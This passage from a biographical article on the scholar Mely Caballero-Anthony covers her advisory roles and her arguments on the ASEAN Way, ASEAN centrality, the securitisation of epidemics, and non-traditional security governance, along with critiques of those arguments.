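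UNODA lists the same three subjects for the Board's session in New York from 28 to 30 June. The Secretary-General's report on the year's work, the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2017), followed on 21 July. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy judged that the Board's recommendations on emerging technology were "unlikely to carry much weight". The talks on autonomous weapons are a partial counterexample, though in that case governments had a suitable treaty forum and were willing to use it.

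The Board has discussed AI again since she left. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025) describes an exercise in which members considered how science and technology, including AI, might affect peace and security by 2045.

### Other advisory roles

Caballero-Anthony has held several other advisory posts, most of them on subjects she also studied at RSIS. The dates below come from RSIS, except for the UNIDIR fellowship, which is listed on UNIDIR's 2026 page, and the vice-presidency, which comes from Climate Diplomacy's profile.

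| Body | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| UN Academic Advisory Council on Mediation | Member | 2012–2017 |
| Second Murdoch Commission, on food security in Asia | Co-chair | 2014–2016 |
| International Studies Association (ISA) | Vice-president | 2015–2017 |
| ISA task force on the Global South | Member | 2018–2021 or 2019–2022 |
| International Experts Group on Climate Security | Member | 2018–2019 |
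| Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, on nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament | Member | From 2019 |
| Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), human security project | Adviser | From 2019 |
| ASEAN Public Health Emergency Coordination System | Member of technical advisory group | 2021–2022 |
| Global Health Diplomacy Institutional Network | Member | From 2024 |
| UNIDIR | Senior fellow | Listed in 2026 |

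The dates of the ISA task force are uncertain. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute set up the climate group to advise Sweden and Germany on climate and security while they served on the UN Security Council.

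## Books and main arguments

Caballero-Anthony's two main single-authored books are about how ASEAN manages conflict (2005) and how Southeast Asia deals with non-military dangers (2018). She revised parts of both books' arguments in related articles and edited volumes.

### The ASEAN Way

ASEAN governments reach consensus when no member objects strongly enough to block a decision. Tanyag (2024) uses the Malay words *musyawarah* (consultation) and *mufakat* (consensus) for this aspect of the ASEAN Way, and notes that most discussion treats the whole approach as needing reform.

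In *Regional Security in Southeast Asia* (2005), the revised version of her doctoral thesis, Caballero-Anthony argues that the "ASEAN way" of managing regional security was already changing. Crises had exposed its limits, some member states were becoming democracies, and people outside government had begun to take part in regional affairs.

Caballero-Anthony looks for change in ASEAN's "mechanisms of conflict management", the techniques a regional organisation can use to contain or settle a dispute. In the chapter *ASEAN's Mechanisms of Conflict Management*, she draws on the political scientist Muthiah Alagappa to list eight: norm-building, assurance, community-building, deterrence, non-intervention, isolation, intervention and internationalisation. She asks whether each is feasible and relevant to the given conflict. She thinks that for most regional organisations the answer often depends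 on their institutional capacity.

Caballero-Anthony then works through five cases, starting with Cambodia, where she sees the ASEAN Way tested to its limits. Vietnam invaded the country in December 1978 and installed a new government. ASEAN refused to recognise it and campaigned at the United Nations for a Vietnamese withdrawal. In Alagappa's terms, this was isolation and internationalisation rather than quiet consultation. ASEAN kept pressing the issue for over a decade, but the 1991 peace agreements also depended on the major powers.

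Her second case, the ASEAN Regional Forum of 1994, extended ASEAN's methods to outside powers such as China and the United States. The Forum fits her thesis less easily than Cambodia does, because the methods spread without changing much.

The other three cases are about pressure for change from inside the region. Unofficial experts in track two institutes helped to design the forum by proposing a regional security dialogue before governments created it. The financial crisis of 1997, which Caballero-Anthony covers in the chapter "Turning Points Beyond the Comfort Zone?", then showed that ASEAN had little money and few mechanisms for helping its members. In 1998 Surin Pitsuwan, then Thailand's foreign minister, proposed that members speak openly about domestic problems that affected their neighbours, but most of them accepted only a weaker version. Her last case is civil society, which gained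 its own regional meeting in 2000 with the first ASEAN People's Assembly.

These cases are good evidence that more people were taking part in regional politics, but weaker evidence that governments had changed how they made decisions, because scholars and activists could only advise them.

### Has ASEAN moved beyond it?

See Seng Tan, a colleague at RSIS, takes up her phrase in a sceptical essay, *Not Quite Beyond the 'ASEAN Way'?*. ASEAN adopted a charter in 2007 that gave it a legal personality and new procedures for settling disputes. But Tan points out that the charter also turned consensus and non-interference into formal rules. Members had never activated the High Council that their 1976 treaty provided for disputes, and had not used ASEAN's newer procedures.

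Some ASEAN members did go to court, but outside ASEAN. Indonesia and Malaysia took their dispute over the islands of Ligitan and Sipadan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled for Malaysia in 2002. In 2008 the court awarded Pedra Branca, which Malaysia also claimed, to Singapore. Tan sees such cases as selective, strategic choices by individual governments, not as evidence of a general commitment to law. The charter may have made ASEAN less flexible, because some members can now go ahead of the others on economic agreements only if all members consent.

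Tan makes a strong case that ASEAN has not become an organisation that settles disputes by rules. This is less of a challenge to Caballero-Anthony's claims about track-two diplomacy and civil society, which are not Tan's subject.

She has since moved closer to Tan's position. In *The ASEAN Way and the Changing Security Environment* (2022), she argues that ASEAN still prefers to handle security informally, despite the crisis in Myanmar, Chinese pressure in the South China Sea and rivalry between China and the United States. She credits this approach with limited success and says the need to adapt it is more urgent than ever.

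In *Conflict Management and Atrocity Prevention in Southeast Asia*, Caballero-Anthony (2023) called ASEAN's norms "sticky" and proposed a "negotiated 'ASEAN Way'" based on human security and positive peace, a term from peace research for a society free of structural injustice and deprivation as well as war. In 2005 she had described a change that was under way, but by 2022 she was describing one that ASEAN still had to make.

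### ASEAN centrality

Officials often speak of "ASEAN centrality", the claim that ASEAN holds the central place in Asian regional diplomacy. Soon after leaving the Secretariat, Caballero-Anthony (2014), in *Understanding ASEAN's centrality*, complained that nobody had defined it. She borrowed a definition from social network analysis, the study of how ties between people or organisations give some of them influence. It has three measures:

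- Degree is the number of ties an organisation has.
- Closeness is how near it is to all the others, directly or through intermediaries.
- Betweenness is how far it lies between others, above all between groups that it connects.

She considers ASEAN strong on all three and thinks betweenness is the most important. ASEAN convenes the Regional Forum, the East Asia Summit and several other bodies, so it connects powers that distrust one another. No major power would let another lead the region, but all can accept a group of militarily weak states that threatens nobody. ASEAN's position makes up for its lack of material power.

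Her best evidence is ASEAN's control over membership. Countries that wanted to join the East Asia Summit had to sign ASEAN's Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, which rules out force in settling disputes. The United States had reservations about this but eventually signed.

Her evidence on agenda-setting is weaker. The summit began in 2005 with five areas of cooperation: energy, finance, disaster management, avian influenza and education. By 2011 the agenda also included maritime security. She credits ASEAN with steering this expansion, but she also says ASEAN had to accommodate the interests of new members.

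She does not calculate network scores, so "high betweenness" remains a judgement about ASEAN's position. Measuring it would require counting the major powers' direct ties with one another through embassies, summits and trade talks. Even so, the idea helps explain why much stronger countries attend meetings that ASEAN runs.

Most of the weaknesses she identifies lie within ASEAN. In July 2012, its foreign ministers met in Phnom Penh and, for the first time in 45 years, failed to issue a joint communiqué, because Cambodia, the chair, refused to include their discussions on the South China Sea. Members had not converged on values such as democracy, despite the commitments in the ASEAN Charter. There were large wealth gaps between them, and the Secretariat needed strengthening to coordinate their many projects.

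This complicates her criticism of the political scientist Lee Jones, who argued in 2010 that ASEAN's ability to lead depends on reaching consensus and mobilising resources. She replied that this cannot fully explain why people still called ASEAN central when it had so few resources. That is a fair point about how ASEAN gained its position, but she also says ASEAN needs consensus and capacity to keep it, so she and Jones largely agree on this question.

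She cited Myanmar's political opening, including the opposition's victory in 43 of the 44 seats it contested in the April 2012 by-elections, as a sign that ASEAN could slowly influence a member's behaviour. The army seized power again in February 2021, which weakens this example.

Other scholars have since defined ASEAN centrality differently. E-International Relations' *ASEAN Centrality and Its Narratives in an Evolving Regional Order* lists several definitions, including ASEAN as leader, convener, hub and mere convenience, and cites her article on the network of institutions ASEAN has built. In 2022 she and Ralf Emmers added an outside threat to her list of weaknesses. China had created its own institutions, and the United States was promoting the Quad, a security grouping with Japan, India and Australia. ASEAN loses some of its value as a go-between if the major powers build forums without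 it.

### Securitisation

Caballero-Anthony defines non-traditional security broadly. In *Non-traditional security challenges, regional governance, and the ASEAN Political Security Community (APSC)*, she includes any mainly non-military challenge to "the survival and well-being of peoples and states", even drug trafficking. She also stresses that these problems cross borders and that no government can solve them alone, a view reflected in the subtitle of a textbook she edited, *An Introduction to Non-Traditional Security Studies: A Transnational Approach* (2016).

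Securitisation theory, developed by a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School, is an account of how such problems come to count as security issues. Jones and Hameiri summarise it in *Probing the Links between Political Economy and Non-Traditional Security*. A person with authority first describes an issue as a threat to the existence of something people value, such as the state or the population. If an audience accepts this description, the issue rises to the top of the political agenda or even above normal politics, and leaders can use urgent and exceptional measures. Under this theory, a claim that the audience rejects is only an attempt at securitisation.

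In *Non-Traditional Security in Asia: Dilemmas in Securitisation* (2006), Caballero-Anthony, Emmers and Amitav Acharya applied securitisation theory to Asian cases. They and their contributors asked who had presented an issue as a threat, whose security was at stake and how far the attempt had succeeded. They also asked whether it had led to better policy, a question the original theory does not require. This made the theory more useful to governments, because a leader can persuade the public that a problem is a grave threat and still handle it badly.

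Critics object that non-traditional security stretches the word "security" too far. When the United States brought HIV/AIDS to the UN Security Council in 2000, many countries made a similar objection, saying the Council was the wrong place for "social and economic issues". The objection has returned with the rivalry between the major powers. *Pendulum swings rather than paradigm shifts* cites Elbridge Colby, a former US defence official, who in 2020 urged Washington to concentrate on great-power competition instead of shared global problems.

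Caballero-Anthony replies by pointing to the scale of the harm. She wrote in 2003 that AIDS had done more social, economic and political damage in sub-Saharan Africa than war. This shows that disease deserves money and attention, but not that governments should call it a security threat. Her definition makes the problem harder, because almost any failure of public policy affects people's well-being and so could count as a security threat. The case for the label therefore depends on whether it leads governments to act better, and her writing on epidemics is the best place to test that.

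### From SARS to COVID-19

She published *SARS* through RSIS on 11 April 2003, when the disease had killed at least 111 people in 20 countries. She argued that most governments "medicalise" an epidemic, leaving it to doctors and health ministries until it reaches alarming proportions, and that they should "securitise" it earlier. China had taken four and a half months to alert the World Health Organization (WHO), partly because officials first had to classify the disease. International rules required countries to report only cholera, yellow fever and plague, and the WHO could not enforce even that requirement.

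In *SARS*, a revised version from the next month, Caballero-Anthony (2003) went further and argued that health was too important to leave solely to medical professionals and bureaucrats. She cited estimates of the economic cost ranging from US$30 billion to US$150 billion.

Her own account of China's delay raises a difficulty, because it suggests that a government that regards an outbreak as a matter of national security may share less information about it. She reports that the authorities feared economic damage if news of the disease leaked. If so, they already saw the disease as more than a medical problem, and that gave them a reason to hide it.

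Securitisation can also justify coercion, since exceptional measures are part of its definition. Jones and Hameiri note that governments met SARS with "quite draconian" quarantine, although SARS killed fewer than 800 people worldwide. The influenza of 1918–19 killed more people than the First World War, but governments did not treat it as a security problem in its own right. In May 2003, while reporting praise for Singapore's active response, Caballero-Anthony mentioned that some media had called the country's quarantine "draconian". She did not discuss what limits such measures should have.

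Caballero-Anthony recommended that ministries work together, that countries share information about outbreaks, and that poor communities have clean water and basic health care. She cited a WHO commission's estimate that basic care could prevent about half of the 17.7 million annual deaths from infectious diseases. Most of her recommendations needed no emergency powers, and she seems to have used "securitise" mainly to mean that governments should give health a higher priority.

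Over the next five years she wrote about what should happen after the alarm was raised. A working paper in June 2005 dealt with gaps in Asia's preparations for the next pandemic. In a 2006 article she linked securitisation to global public goods, such as disease surveillance, which benefit every country but which each is tempted to leave others to provide. In *Non-traditional security and infectious diseases in ASEAN* (2008), she called for "going beyond the rhetoric of securitization" and building lasting institutions. She argued that pandemics were pushing ASEAN towards closer cooperation, but that its efforts would remain inadequate without a broader approach based on human security.

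The security label did have some effect. *Reinforcing Health Security in ASEAN* (2015), by her centre at RSIS, described SARS as the event that securitised infectious disease in the region and as a milestone in health cooperation. ASEAN's health ministers and leaders had held special meetings within weeks of the outbreak. But SARS was frightening, expensive and nearby, so they might have met even without the label.

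By 2018 she was worried that pandemics took up too much of the agenda. In *Health and human security challenges in Asia*, she asked ASEAN to give more attention to antimicrobial resistance, climate-related disease and rising non-communicable illness. In their introduction to a 2020 book, Caballero-Anthony and Gong argued that governments now had to build capacity and strengthen regional institutions.

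During the COVID-19 pandemic, Caballero-Anthony wrote about both the disease and its effects on society. Her 2020 commentaries for RSIS covered social safety nets (March), health diplomacy (April), the logic of reopening (July) and vaccine nationalism (August). In 2022 she and Noel Morada edited a book on COVID-19 and the prevention of atrocities. With Yoichi Mine and Sachiko Ishikawa, she edited *Human Security and Empowerment in Asia: Beyond the Pandemic* (2024). In human security, empowerment means strengthening people's ability to protect themselves rather than relying only on the state to protect them. She had raised the idea earlier in her commentary on SARS, the last part of which she titled "Strategies for Protection and Empowerment".

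Her view therefore changed mainly in emphasis. In 2003 she thought the main obstacle was governments' failure to see disease as a security threat. From 2008 she was more concerned that they would declare it a threat but fail to build anything lasting. Her focus on human security is also her best answer to the worry about coercion, because it makes the people under quarantine the ones whose security counts. It still leaves open how much freedom a government may take from some people to protect others.

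### Security governance

In her second major book, *Negotiating Governance on Non-Traditional Security in Southeast Asia and Beyond* (2018), Caballero-Anthony asks who manages non-traditional security threats in practice. In security governance, governments and others manage a threat jointly, with no single authority in charge of them all. She calls the participants "security governors". At the book's launch, she said that they include companies, non-governmental organisations, faith-based movements and communities of experts (RSIS, 2019). They can help set the agenda, provide money and other resources, look for joint policies and press governments to observe norms.

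She studies them at local, national and regional level in four areas: pandemics, cross-border pollution, irregular migration and humanitarian crises. She concludes that the region is moving towards "state-plus" governance, in which states keep a significant role but cooperation also depends on many other participants. This develops an idea from her 2005 book, which argued that scholars and activists had helped to change ASEAN. The 2018 book describes such groups doing practical work, including delivering relief after a disaster.

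Koga (2020) reviewed the book in *Perspectives on Politics*, and Pennisi di Floristella (2021) reviewed it in the *Journal of Southeast Asian Studies*. At the launch, Kanti Bajpai, a professor at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, praised it for combining theory with evidence and for being practical. On the publisher's page, Acharya calls it "the definitive book on the subject" from a Southeast Asian perspective. He is a leading specialist, but he also advised Caballero-Anthony's thesis and edited books with her, and publishers choose endorsements to sell books.

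Hameiri, Jones and Sandor (2018) made a more searching criticism of the whole field in *Security Governance and the Politics of State Transformation*, published the same year as her book. They credited research on security governance with showing how many kinds of participant now take part, but argued that it should move from description to explanation. Identifying security governors does not explain why they succeed with one problem and fail with another.

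### Domestic interests

In *The Politics and Governance of Non-Traditional Security* (2013), Shahar Hameiri and Lee Jones argue that efforts to manage a cross-border danger usually involve attempts to move control of it away from national governments, for example to regional networks or specialised agencies. Some groups gain from this and others lose, so they fight over it, and the resulting policy depends on who wins.

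Their main example is the haze from fires in Indonesia that regularly drifts over Singapore and Malaysia. Observers often blame ASEAN's failure to stop it on the norm of non-interference. Jones, in *Governing Non-Traditional Security, Rescaling the State in Southeast Asia*, says ASEAN did try to change how Indonesian agencies worked, and the environment ministries of Singapore and Malaysia ran projects in Indonesia. But the palm oil industry resisted at the national level, and local governments that put business first underfunded the agencies. Officials ended up focusing on small farmers. Singaporean and Malaysian companies also had a stake in the plantations.

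According to Progress in Political Economy's *Governing Borderless Threats*, Indonesia's large poultry companies diverted a UN agency's bird flu control projects onto households that kept a few chickens, although the outbreaks began on commercial farms.

These cases seriously challenge Caballero-Anthony's arguments. Indonesia's government had allowed foreign involvement, so non-interference alone cannot explain the result. She counts the private sector among her security governors, but here companies were an obstacle. Securitisation did not solve the problem either. She called the haze a "grave threat to human security" in the title of a 2015 commentary, years after ASEAN had begun to treat it as a common danger.

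The closest she has come to a reply is *Keeping the Peace in Southeast Asia*, a 2022 article with Emmers. They argue that domestic politics shapes ASEAN's security practices more than any wish to build a regional community does. They say governments worry most about economic development, social cohesion and threats to their own people, and prefer informal cooperation because it leaves them room to deal with these concerns. They cite her 2005 book among works that stress the influence of ASEAN's norms, an approach they now consider insufficient by itself.

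This concedes a good deal to Hameiri and Jones, but the two pairs mean different things by domestic politics. Caballero-Anthony and Emmers are mostly concerned with problems a government faces on behalf of the whole country, while Hameiri and Jones ask which groups inside the country can shape policy to their advantage. The 2022 argument can explain why Indonesia would guard its sovereignty, but not why small farmers bore the burden of the fires and the bird flu while large companies escaped it.
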